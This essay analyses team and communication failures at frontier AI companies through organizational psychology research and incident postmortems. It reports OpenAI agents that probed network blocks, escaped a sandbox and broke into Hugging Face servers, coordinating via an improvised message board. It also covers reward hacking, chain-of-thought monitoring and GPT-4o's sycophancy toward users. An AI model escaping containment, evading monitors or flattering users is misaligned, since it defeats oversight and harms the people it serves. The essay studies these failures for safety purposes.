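# Team failures in companies building advanced AI: communication, monitoring and coordination

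## Teams in AI companies and how their failures are studied

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Building such a model takes many teams that depend on each other's work and knowledge. A team failure is a breakdown in that exchange. An engineer may know something that never reaches the people who need it, or everyone may assume that somebody else has checked a result. Two teams can also each do their own job correctly and still produce parts that fail when combined. Organizational psychologists have studied such breakdowns for decades, mainly in cockpits, hospitals and laboratory groups. There is much less evidence from inside AI companies, and most of it comes from the companies' own accounts of incidents.

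### From data to release

Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) and more than a billion images in the training data for Claude Opus 5. The text includes prose in many languages, code, mathematical data and synthetic (computer-generated) text. In pretraining, the first long phase of training, the model learns to predict the next token in this material.

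The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Staff have to build these tasks, each with an instruction, some files and tools, and a grader. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company's August 2026 account of how its models broke into another firm's servers, describes a task that went wrong. On May 8 OpenAI gave an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) a spreadsheet exercise that relied on files in Google Drive, inside an environment that blocked the internet. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a way around the block and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach the internet through a server that stored software packages. The exercise and the block were each reasonable on their own. OpenAI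 does not say who wrote the exercise or who set the network rules, so a poor handover between two groups is plausible but unconfirmed.

Faulty tasks and graders can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect the reward by a method its trainers never intended (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One way to catch this is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, but someone has to decide which chains of thought to read. Before the incident, OpenAI had applied this monitoring mainly to its own staff's use of coding models and less to research runs.

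Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, and staff run them during development and before a release. One of OpenAI's tests, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI runs it without the filters that stop customers from using a model for hacking, so that it can measure the model's full ability. Without those filters, evaluators rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that keeps the model away from other systems. If the sandbox fails to contain the model, removing the filters was unsafe, even if the evaluators followed every instruction.

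At release, evaluation results go to people who did not produce them. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of safety leaders from several functions judges a model's capabilities and the adequacy of its safeguards, then makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Such a group needs to know exactly what the evaluators tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for example, had the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but Fable 5 had extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where those safeguards did not trigger, and about as well as an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, where they did. A score reported without the name of the configuration would mislead the people reviewing the release.

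After release, staff watch for misuse and for faults that testing missed. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes a strategy of defense in depth, in which developers combine safeguards at the training, deployment and monitoring stages so that the failure of one does less damage. Monitoring staff also have to pass what they learn back to the people who build training tasks. Checks made only at release would miss some models, such as the research prototype that drove OpenAI's July 2026 incident, which the company never planned to release.

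### One incident at three levels

An incident at a company building advanced AI can be studied at the micro level of the individual, the meso level of teams and the links between them, or the macro level of the whole organization or industry.

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Described at the micro level, this was a failure of judgment. On-call staff let the evaluation continue after a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the meso level, it was a failure to share knowledge. An internal team had noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that there was disallowed internet access. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible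 for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the board and of the significance of the agents' messages. At the macro level, OpenAI ran research models with fewer safeguards than its commercial ones, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that Europe's rules may not cover the internal-only model that the company blamed.

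Each description leads to a different remedy: better training for the person on call, a way for the May observation to reach the responders, or a change in the law. The meso level is the easiest to overlook because every team involved may have been competent at its own work. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue. It later attributed the break-in to misaligned behavior, meaning behavior its developers had not intended. According to its technical report, such a case can require expertise from alignment, safety, security and post-training teams (post-training is the later training that shapes much of a model's behavior). Few people on call will have all four kinds of expertise.

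### What teams do

Psychologists' most widely used vocabulary for the work that happens between people comes from *A temporally based framework and taxonomy of team processes* (Marks, Mathieu and Zaccaro, 2001). The paper defines team process as the interdependent acts by which members organize task work toward a shared goal, turning inputs such as expertise, equipment and money into results. For example, writing a grader is task work, while telling the evaluators that the grader has changed is team process.

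Their framework divides a team's time into performance episodes, periods in which the team does a piece of work and then assesses it. Of its ten processes, transition processes happen before and between episodes, action processes during them, and interpersonal processes throughout.

| When | Process | What members do |
|---|---|---|
| Transition | Mission analysis | Identify the task, its difficulties and the resources for it |
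| Transition | Goal specification | Set goals and rank them |
| Transition | Strategy formulation and planning | Choose a course of action, with contingency plans |
| Action | Monitoring progress toward goals | Gauge how far the team has come, and tell one another |
| Action | Systems monitoring | Track resources and conditions around the team |
| Action | Team monitoring and backup | Give colleagues feedback or coaching, or help with the task itself |
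| Action | Coordination | Align the timing and order of members' actions |
| Interpersonal | Conflict management | Prevent disagreements or deal with them |
| Interpersonal | Motivation and confidence building | Keep up members' drive and belief in the work |
| Interpersonal | Affect management | Help one another cope with stress and frustration |

Episodes overlap, and a team can be in the action phase of one project while it plans the next, as is normal in a company that trains several models at once. The distinction between systems monitoring and team monitoring is also useful for AI companies. An automatic alert about a failing server is part of systems monitoring. Team monitoring happens when a colleague rereads the on-call engineer's conclusion and asks whether it is correct. A company can have a lot of systems monitoring and almost no team monitoring.

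All ten processes are things people do, unlike states such as confidence or trust, which people feel and which may result from the processes. Researchers have often failed to separate the two. *The Development and Construct Validity of a Team Processes Survey Measure* (2020) gives the example of an earlier questionnaire that measured how confident a work group was, whereas the taxonomy covers what members did to build that confidence. The survey that Mathieu, Luciano and colleagues present in the paper has versions of 50, 30 and 10 questions, and was the first they knew of to cover all ten processes with several questions each. Data from more than 700 teams largely fitted both the ten processes and their grouping into three.

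### Whether teamwork goes with performance

Most of the evidence on this question consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities move together. It ranges from −1 to +1, where 0 means there is no straight-line relation and +1 means one quantity rises in exact proportion to the other. If *r* is 0.3 and both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a team in the top half for teamwork has about a 60 percent chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

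Experiments more often report a standardized effect size, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If training has an effect of 0.5, the average trained team does better than about 69 percent of untrained teams. A meta-analysis combines these figures from many studies, usually giving larger studies more weight, and can test whether the result changes with circumstances.

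LePine, Piccolo and colleagues (2008), in *A meta-analysis of teamwork processes*, applied this method to the taxonomy. Teams with better processes performed better, and their members were more satisfied. These relationships were similar in strength for transition, action and interpersonal processes, so a manager cannot use the meta-analysis to argue that monitoring deserves more attention than planning, or the reverse. They were also similar whether researchers measured one narrow process or teamwork as a whole. The link with performance depended somewhat on team size and on how much members needed one another's work.

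It also leaves the direction of cause open. In a search of fourteen journals, Mathieu and colleagues found 29 studies measuring at least one of the ten processes, and 23 of them relied on surveys filled in by the team members themselves. People who know that their project succeeded may well remember its teamwork as better than it was. LePine and colleagues acknowledged that few studies had looked at how the narrower processes relate to one another. The general finding that good teamwork and good results go together is solid enough, but claims that a particular process causes a particular result need experiments.

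### Applications to AI development

Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of research to AI in *Organizational Risks*. They used the Challenger shuttle disaster, Chernobyl and Three Mile Island to argue that accidents happen even without competitive pressure or malice. They recommended the habits of high reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which study every anomaly and near miss, but warned that these habits would not be enough for AI. Their clearest AI example happened at OpenAI. During a code cleanup, researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward in a training run, so that training favored the opposite of what they wanted. The model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody stopped the run. The sign error was a micro-level failure, but letting the run continue all night was a monitoring failure.

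In *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence*, Salmon, Baber and colleagues (2023) collected the views of ten researchers on what human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, could offer. They found little evidence that the field was influencing AI development programs, and one of their proposals was to collaborate with developers.

Workshop sessions held in June and July 2024 dealt more directly with teams. The proceedings, the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), record participants' opinions and are not endorsed as a consensus. In the chapter *Safety in Context*, Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School observes that team members often come from different backgrounds and seldom discuss their differences, so they make false assumptions about how others see technical and social realities. Melissa Valentine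 of Stanford described data scientists in a mixed team who had too little authority to defend analytic practices they thought important. Much of the discussion concerned organizations that use AI, such as hospitals and call centers, and neither the workshop nor the two 2023 papers measured teams inside a frontier company. Whether findings from other industries apply to these companies is therefore an open question, and direct evidence has to come from incidents.

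### Reading a company's postmortem

A postmortem is a written account of an incident, its causes and the planned corrections. It can contain detail that no survey would capture, but the people who write it already know the outcome and usually work for the company involved.

People who know how an event turned out tend to judge it as more foreseeable than it was, an error called hindsight bias. The June 27 alert at OpenAI concerned a port sweep, a systematic probing of network connections. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test that has models attack software. The alert looks like a clear warning to a reader who knows about Hugging Face, but the staff on call may have seen it as expected activity from a hacking test. Judging their decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they had handled and what share had turned out to be harmless.

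The bias can grow as an account is retold. OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The headline of Constantin's article contains the stronger claim that earlier signals could have prevented the breach. OpenAI also wrote that on-call staff "advised" that stopping the run was not required, while Axios reported that they determined this. The difference matters for studying teams because advice implies that someone else could have decided otherwise.

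OpenAI's statement that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach calls for similar caution, because OpenAI expanded that monitoring after it knew what to look for. How often the system would have raised false alarms matters just as much.

Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI limited its report to technical lessons and said it was reviewing its response processes separately, so the report omits much of what researchers who study teams would want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders can see what the on-call staff advised but cannot tell whether the staff lacked information, misread it or felt pressure to keep the run going.

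OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment and that, apart from exceptions they mark, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They investigated the agents' behavior, but not OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, objected that OpenAI had chosen the investigators and decided what they saw. Hugging Face also published a postmortem, which can confirm what the agents did on its servers but not what OpenAI's teams told each other, for which OpenAI is the only source.

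Even a complete and candid postmortem would lack a comparison with projects that ended without an incident. Suppose staff had dismissed an early alert in nine out of ten serious incidents. If they had also done so in nine out of ten uneventful projects, dismissing alerts would not distinguish the bad outcomes from the good ones. If they had done so in only one out of ten, it would be a strong lead. Postmortems supply the rate for incidents but almost never the rate for uneventful projects, because companies rarely write up a project in which nothing happened.

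The incidents that become public are not a random sample. At the National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that rewarding people for having no accidents can encourage them not to report accidents. A company that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds may therefore look worse than one that does neither.

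## Warnings a group has but does not use

A team can make a bad decision even though its members together know enough to make a good one. In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the best option becomes clear only if members pool facts that each holds alone. A group can fail to do this even when everyone is competent and willing to speak, because people tend to discuss what they all already know. A warning that only one person knows about may never come up.

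### The student president experiment

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) created this situation in a laboratory. Groups of four university students read about three fictional candidates for student body president and then met to choose one. Each candidate's profile had 16 items, which other people had rated beforehand as good, bad or neutral. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. By these ratings, A was the best candidate.

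Some groups received the complete profiles. In other groups, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Every student had a different pair, so the group together still had all eight good points. In one version, the students also read all four of B's good points but only one bad point each, which made B look better to every member.

Among students with complete profiles, 67 percent preferred A before the discussion. In the version that favored B, 25 percent preferred A and 61 percent preferred B. Discussion could have corrected this, since every student knew two good things about A that the others had not read. The researchers had also warned the students that their colleagues might have different information. Support for B still rose to 75 percent after the discussion. Of all the groups with divided information, 18 percent chose A, compared with 83 percent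 of the fully informed groups.

The students also wrote down what they remembered about the candidates before and after the discussion. In the groups with divided information, they remembered more of the winner's good points afterwards, even though most of them had already read those points. Their memory of the winner's bad points did not improve significantly, although their colleagues had read bad points that they had not. Stasser and Titus gave two reasons: more people might bring up a fact that everybody has read, and people more readily recall and argue for facts that support the option they already prefer.

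### A worked release decision

Suppose six people meet to decide whether to release a model. They all know the same four reasons to go ahead, such as better test scores and lower running costs. Each also knows one reason to delay that nobody else knows. For example, one has watched the model flatter a distressed user, and another has learned that a safety test used an older version. For simplicity, all ten reasons carry equal weight.

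Each of the six people knows the same four reasons to release and a different reason to delay, so all six would vote to release at first. But together they know six reasons to delay and only four to release.

How many of the reasons come up in the meeting depends partly on chance. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p*, independently of the others, and *n* people know it, the probability that the fact surfaces is

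1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one person leaves the fact out. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* people do, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one person mentions it.

| People who know the fact | Chance it surfaces at *p* = 0.3 | Chance it surfaces at *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 51% | 84% |
| 3 | 66% | 94% |
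| 6 | 88% | over 99% |

At *p* = 0.3, the members mention, on average, 3.5 of the four reasons for release and 1.8 of the six reasons for delay. A member will leave knowing more reasons to delay than to release only if at least four of the other five people mention their own reason for delay, which has about a 3 percent chance of happening. The chance is probably lower in practice, because the formula assumes that people who favor release are as likely to mention a reason for delay as one for release.

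A simple precaution is to tell one colleague about the problem before the meeting. By the same formula, this raises the chance that someone mentions it from 30 to 51 percent, provided that the colleague also attends and is as likely to bring it up.

### How large the effect is across studies

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies. They found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among the members than when every member had all of them, according to a summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Adding more people may not help. Larger groups typically talk for longer and spend a greater share of the discussion on facts everyone already has, but not necessarily on facts that only one member has, according to the same summary.

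*Information Sharing and Team Performance*, a broader meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), covered 72 studies with 4,795 groups. Teams that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42 after correction for imprecise measurement. The correlation was 0.50 in studies of how much members discussed facts that only one of them had known, and 0.32 in studies of how openly they talked in general. Differences in method may explain some of that gap, because studies of openness relied more on members' own recollections and on existing teams. The correlation was also much weaker for objective results, such as profits or a simulation score (0.21), than for people's ratings of the team (0.51), although both figures come from only a few studies.

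Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a strong tendency for groups to spend their time on facts that everyone already knew, with a correlation of 0.69. The correlation was 0.62 for problems with a demonstrably correct answer and 0.86 for matters of judgment, though the 0.86 figure is based on only four studies. Whether a model is ready for release is largely a matter of judgment. Teams also shared more when their members resembled one another, and when more of them could have found the answer alone. A company brings safety, product and infrastructure staff into the same meeting because they know different things, but teams tend to share less under those conditions.

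Talking more often, for example by adding a weekly meeting after a bad launch, may do little to help. Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues (2018), in *Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?*, combined 150 results on communication and performance. Performance had a correlation of 0.36 with the quality of communication but only 0.19 with its frequency, and 0.15 when frequency was measured by objective counts. The highest correlation, 0.52, was for information elaboration, in which members contribute information and work through what it means for the task.

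### Strangers with artificial facts

Most hidden-profile experiments use students who have never worked together and have no stake in the answer. Colleagues in a company know one another's expertise and are affected by the decision, so they might do better.

There is some evidence that groups pool information better when some members know each other. In an experiment by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale (*Group composition and decision making*), groups had to identify the culprit in a fictional crime. Groups of strangers were the most likely to succeed when everyone had the same clues. When each member had unique clues, groups that included people who knew each other did better, because they pooled their clues. Experiments with strangers may therefore overstate how often established teams fail.

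The problem does not appear to be confined to strangers. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) observed the same preference for shared facts in medical teams. Marlow and colleagues found that communication had about the same correlation with performance in field studies (0.33) as in laboratory studies (0.29), which suggests that it matters about as much in real workplaces. That comparison covers all kinds of communication and does not directly test hidden profiles. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes gave participants a stake by paying them for choosing the best candidate, but their groups still found that candidate less often than random guessing would have.

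The objection about artificial facts is harder to answer. An experimenter makes sure that the facts are true, that one option is best, and that the way the facts are divided hides it. In a company, some private worries are mistaken, and nobody knows how often important information is divided this way. The experiments show that a group can overlook information its members have, and which conditions make this likely, but the 18 percent success rate in the student experiment is not an estimate of how often release meetings get the answer right.

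### Facts that come up but do not count

A fact may never reach the people making a decision, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's incident leaders did not know about a message board that another team had seen. Or the group may hear the fact but give it too little weight. These failures need different remedies, because urging people to speak up does not help when everyone has already heard the concern.

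Someone still has to mention a fact before the group can use it. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that every member already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Members must then notice and understand the information before they can use it, as Klocke (2007) points out in *Decision Making in Small Groups*. A fact that several people know has an advantage here too, because they repeat it. Repetition adds no evidence. In the release example, three people who each mention the better test scores have given only one reason. But *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* presents experiments in which people failed to correct for repetition.

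People also hold on to their first preference. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* notes that individuals stick to a wrong initial choice in hidden-profile tasks even when no group influences them. Experiments that compared such individuals with real groups suggest that almost half of all groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even after sharing all their facts. A perfect system for sharing information would therefore solve only part of the problem.

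### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

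Before the launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers, staff who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

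OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' subjective impressions alone, despite good evaluations and A/B test results. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call." The company writes only that "we" decided, without naming a person or committee. Outsiders cannot tell whether the testers took part in the decision, or whether anyone asked them for examples of what had felt off.

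OpenAI says it weighed the testers' concern against the metrics, so the concern did reach the people deciding, but they gave it too little weight. Other knowledge never entered the decision in a usable form. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. A researcher who studied emotional reliance might have recognized what the testers had noticed, but OpenAI does not report whether the researchers and testers spoke.

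The favorable A/B test results were probably weaker evidence than they appeared. Training had rewarded the model partly for earning thumbs-up ratings, which are also one of the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests. A model that had learned to please people would probably do well on such a test, whether or not it was good for them. OpenAI does not make this connection itself, but it acknowledges that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy.

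In fairness to whoever made the decision, "slightly off" is a vague warning, and OpenAI does not disclose how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

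OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch. The first promise addresses how much weight a tester's warning carries, but the company did not explain how strong a concern would have to be to stop a release, or who would judge it.

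### Anthropic's three bugs

In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the cause was three separate infrastructure bugs that overlapped in time.

The first bug appeared on August 5 and initially sent 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers intended for much longer inputs. On August 29 engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way a system spreads traffic across its servers, and this unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while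 others noticed nothing.

Another bug came from a faulty server configuration that Anthropic deployed on August 25. It occasionally made Claude produce misplaced tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious errors in code.

The remaining bug went back to December 2024, when engineers found that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable next token and they added a workaround. In late August they rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault, which now began to affect answers intermittently, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

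At first the complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic did not investigate until late August. Its evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change made that day. Anthropic wrote that it knew about the growing number of online reports but had no clear way to link them to its recent changes.

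The company had both the complaints and the record of changes, and neither was alarming by itself. The case loosely resembles a hidden profile, because the cause became visible only when someone put the two together. But Anthropic does not describe a meeting where people chose among known options, or say whether different teams held the two pieces of information. Three bugs produced different symptoms on different systems, so the diagnosis would have been difficult even for a team that shared all its information.

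Engineers fixed the routing and withdrew the other faulty changes during September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, shows that the company added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models on September 12 and closed the incident on September 17. Anthropic said that it had developed more sensitive evaluations and would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also planned better tools for investigating user reports without sacrificing privacy. On August 29, staff had failed to connect complaints with changes to the system. Anthropic did not explicitly announce a shared timeline of the two, although the new tools might serve that purpose.

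### Genuine dissent and the devil's advocate

Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help by making the discussion more thorough. In one version of their experiment, they gave two members of each group information that favored B and the other two information that favored C. Only 12 percent of these groups chose A, which was no better than the 24 percent among groups in which everyone's information favored B. The comparison included just 38 groups.

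A larger experiment had a different result. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a choice among four job candidates. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that started out divided succeeded significantly more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong. Klocke reports that groups that introduced and repeated more information were more likely to find the best candidate. A person who disagrees may therefore help the group even when wrong, because colleagues have to share more of what they know to settle the disagreement.

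In the release example, all six people arrive in favor of release, so there is no disagreement to build on. One response is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority whatever their own view. In the experiment in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion. They also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The paper cautions that the benefit might be smaller when the facts hide the best option more strongly.

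Appointing someone to argue against the group also seems to work less well than sincere dissent. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with several kinds of devil's advocate and found that the sincere dissenter was better at stimulating the group to think of good solutions. In a hidden profile, the role has another drawback, because it supplies a position to argue for but no new facts. A devil's advocate in the release meeting would still know only one of the six reasons for delay. Asking each of the others what might justify waiting would be more useful than arguing forcefully for it.

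In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues tested a more structured advocacy procedure. It brought out more unshared information than open discussion did, but also more of the information everyone already had.

### Collecting judgments before the discussion

Another approach is to have members write down what they know before they hear from anyone else. In the nominal group technique, for instance, people first list their ideas in silence and then read them out in turn. In the release example, this would raise *p*, the chance that a person mentions a given fact. If each person had a 90 percent chance of listing their private reason for delay, the group would hear 5.4 of the six reasons on average, compared with 1.8 in the open discussion.

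Having members write down what they know before a discussion is not enough on its own. Stasser and Titus had all their students record a preference and list what they remembered beforehand, but most of the groups whose information was divided among members still chose the wrong candidate. Only the researchers received those notes, and for the procedure to help, the group has to see the lists.

The group should also see members' written reasons before their votes. If the six members in the release meeting shared their votes first, they would learn that all of them favor release, which could make each more confident and less inclined to mention a doubt. Sharing reasons would instead show them the six grounds for delay. Members can still vote privately.

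Experiments on structured discussion give this approach some support. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups with a structured discussion shared more information, with a correlation of 0.41. In *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, people who listed and organized all the information about the options were more likely to identify both the best and the worst one. That experiment measured individual decisions, so it is most relevant when people hear facts but underrate them.

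A written list is more useful when its entries are specific. Before the GPT-4o launch, "felt slightly off" would have been a weak entry. The testers could have attached the conversations that had bothered them, so that the people deciding on the launch, and any colleague who worked on emotional reliance, could examine them.

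## Why staff keep concerns to themselves

Someone who knows about a problem may decide not to mention it. Researchers call raising a work concern with someone who could act on it *voice*, and withholding it *silence*. Unlike the students in the hidden-profile experiments, who had little to lose by talking, employees have to consider how speaking up might affect their reputation, their next promotion and their relationship with their manager.

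### Will it help, and what will it cost?

Suppose an engineer notices an odd result in a safety evaluation. There is a 20 percent chance that a real fault caused it, and the company would lose 100 hours of work if nobody caught that fault now. A check takes two hours, and the team lead agrees to such checks half the time. On average, telling the lead saves the company ten hours (0.2 × 0.5 × 100) and takes one (0.5 × 2), so the company should want the engineer to speak up.

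The engineer faces different odds: a 10 percent chance that the lead will check and find a fault, a 40 percent chance that the lead will check and find nothing, and a 50 percent chance that the lead will decline. Little of the time saved goes to the engineer, who may get all the blame for a wasted check. The lead can change this by agreeing to more checks, or by not blaming anyone for checks that find nothing.

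Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees about whether they raised concerns at work. All were part-time MBA students, with jobs in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. At least once, 34 of them had felt unable to tell a boss about an issue they thought was important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. Most gave several reasons for their silence.

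| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 employees |
|---|---|
| Own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Being labeled a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| An organization closed to upward communication | 30% |
| Damage to a working relationship | 27.5% |
| Speaking would change nothing | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Harm to somebody else | 20% |
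| An unsupportive or unapproachable supervisor | 20% |

More people worried about being labelled negatively than about being punished. Milliken and colleagues suggest that the label matters so much because a person known as a troublemaker loses credibility, then gets less information and cooperation from colleagues, and finally does worse work. They also thought that fear distorts people's judgement about whether to speak up, since frightened people more easily recall cases that ended badly.

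The topics interviewees avoided would matter in an AI company. The most common was the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5 percent), followed by problems in how the organization worked (35 percent). A man at a nonprofit said that he and his colleagues generally did not tell project directors about holes in the research process. The interviewers asked for examples of silence, so the figures do not show what share of concerns goes unspoken.

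Of the 34 who had stayed silent, 26 believed that coworkers knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Unlike in a hidden profile, many people knew, yet nobody told the boss. In the earlier release example, each person decided independently whether to mention a fact, but colleagues who have all watched the same manager humiliate someone do not. Several interviewees had learned to keep quiet from what had happened to others.

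### Bad news and unspoken rules

People dislike delivering bad news, even when they face no threat for doing so. Psychologists call this the mum effect. Milliken and colleagues cite studies in which subordinates played down negative information to their superiors. This seemed strongest among people who wanted promotion and did not trust their supervisor, although the evidence was inconsistent. A warning that passes through several layers of management could become a little milder at each one.

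People also carry general beliefs about when speaking up is acceptable. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, identified such beliefs through interviews at a large corporation and a wider survey, then developed questionnaires for five of them in two further studies. The beliefs are that:

- a boss identifies with current practices and will take criticism of them personally;
- a person needs solid data or a solution before speaking;
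- nobody should go over the boss's head;
- nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others;
- speaking up damages a career.

The questionnaire answers helped predict silence even after accounting for other known factors. People who hold these beliefs may not feel afraid, but speaking up may seem out of place to them, so they may keep a concern even from a manager who would have welcomed it. This silence is hard for a manager to notice because nobody appears intimidated.

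The demand for solid data before raising a concern is a particular problem in AI development, where an early sign of trouble is often only an impression. The testers who thought OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update felt slightly off said so without data or a solution. Someone who believed they needed data would have waited for a measurement, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at the time.

Feeling powerless is also one reason staff stay silent, according to three studies described in NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries.

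### The hospital units that reported more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson joined a study of medication errors in hospitals and compared eight units whose managers ranged from punitive to supportive. Harvard Magazine reports that the rate of detected errors rose almost in a straight line with a unit's openness.

Edmondson's explanation was that nurses in the open units were more willing to reveal mistakes. The number of recorded errors is the number people make multiplied by the share they report. A unit that makes 100 errors and reports 20 percent of them will have 20 on record, while a safer unit that makes 60 and reports 60 percent will have 36 and look worse.

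Interviews supported this interpretation. In one unit, a nurse said that because the drugs were so toxic, staff were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about a mistake. A nurse in another unit said, "You get put on trial!" Both units were in the same hospital, so a hospital-wide policy could not have explained the difference.

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* concludes that the study established that error reporting measures safety culture rather than how often errors occur. The study's eight units are too few to establish that. Some of the open units may also have made more errors, and a count of reports cannot show whether staff made more errors or reported more of them. An AI company whose internal incident reports increased after a change of manager would have the same difficulty.

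### Fifty-one teams at a furniture company

The open units seemed to differ from the others in what Edmondson called psychological safety, a shared belief in a team that members will not be punished or embarrassed for asking questions, admitting errors or disagreeing. It differs from closeness, since close friends may avoid disagreeing. It is a property of the team, so members should largely agree about it.

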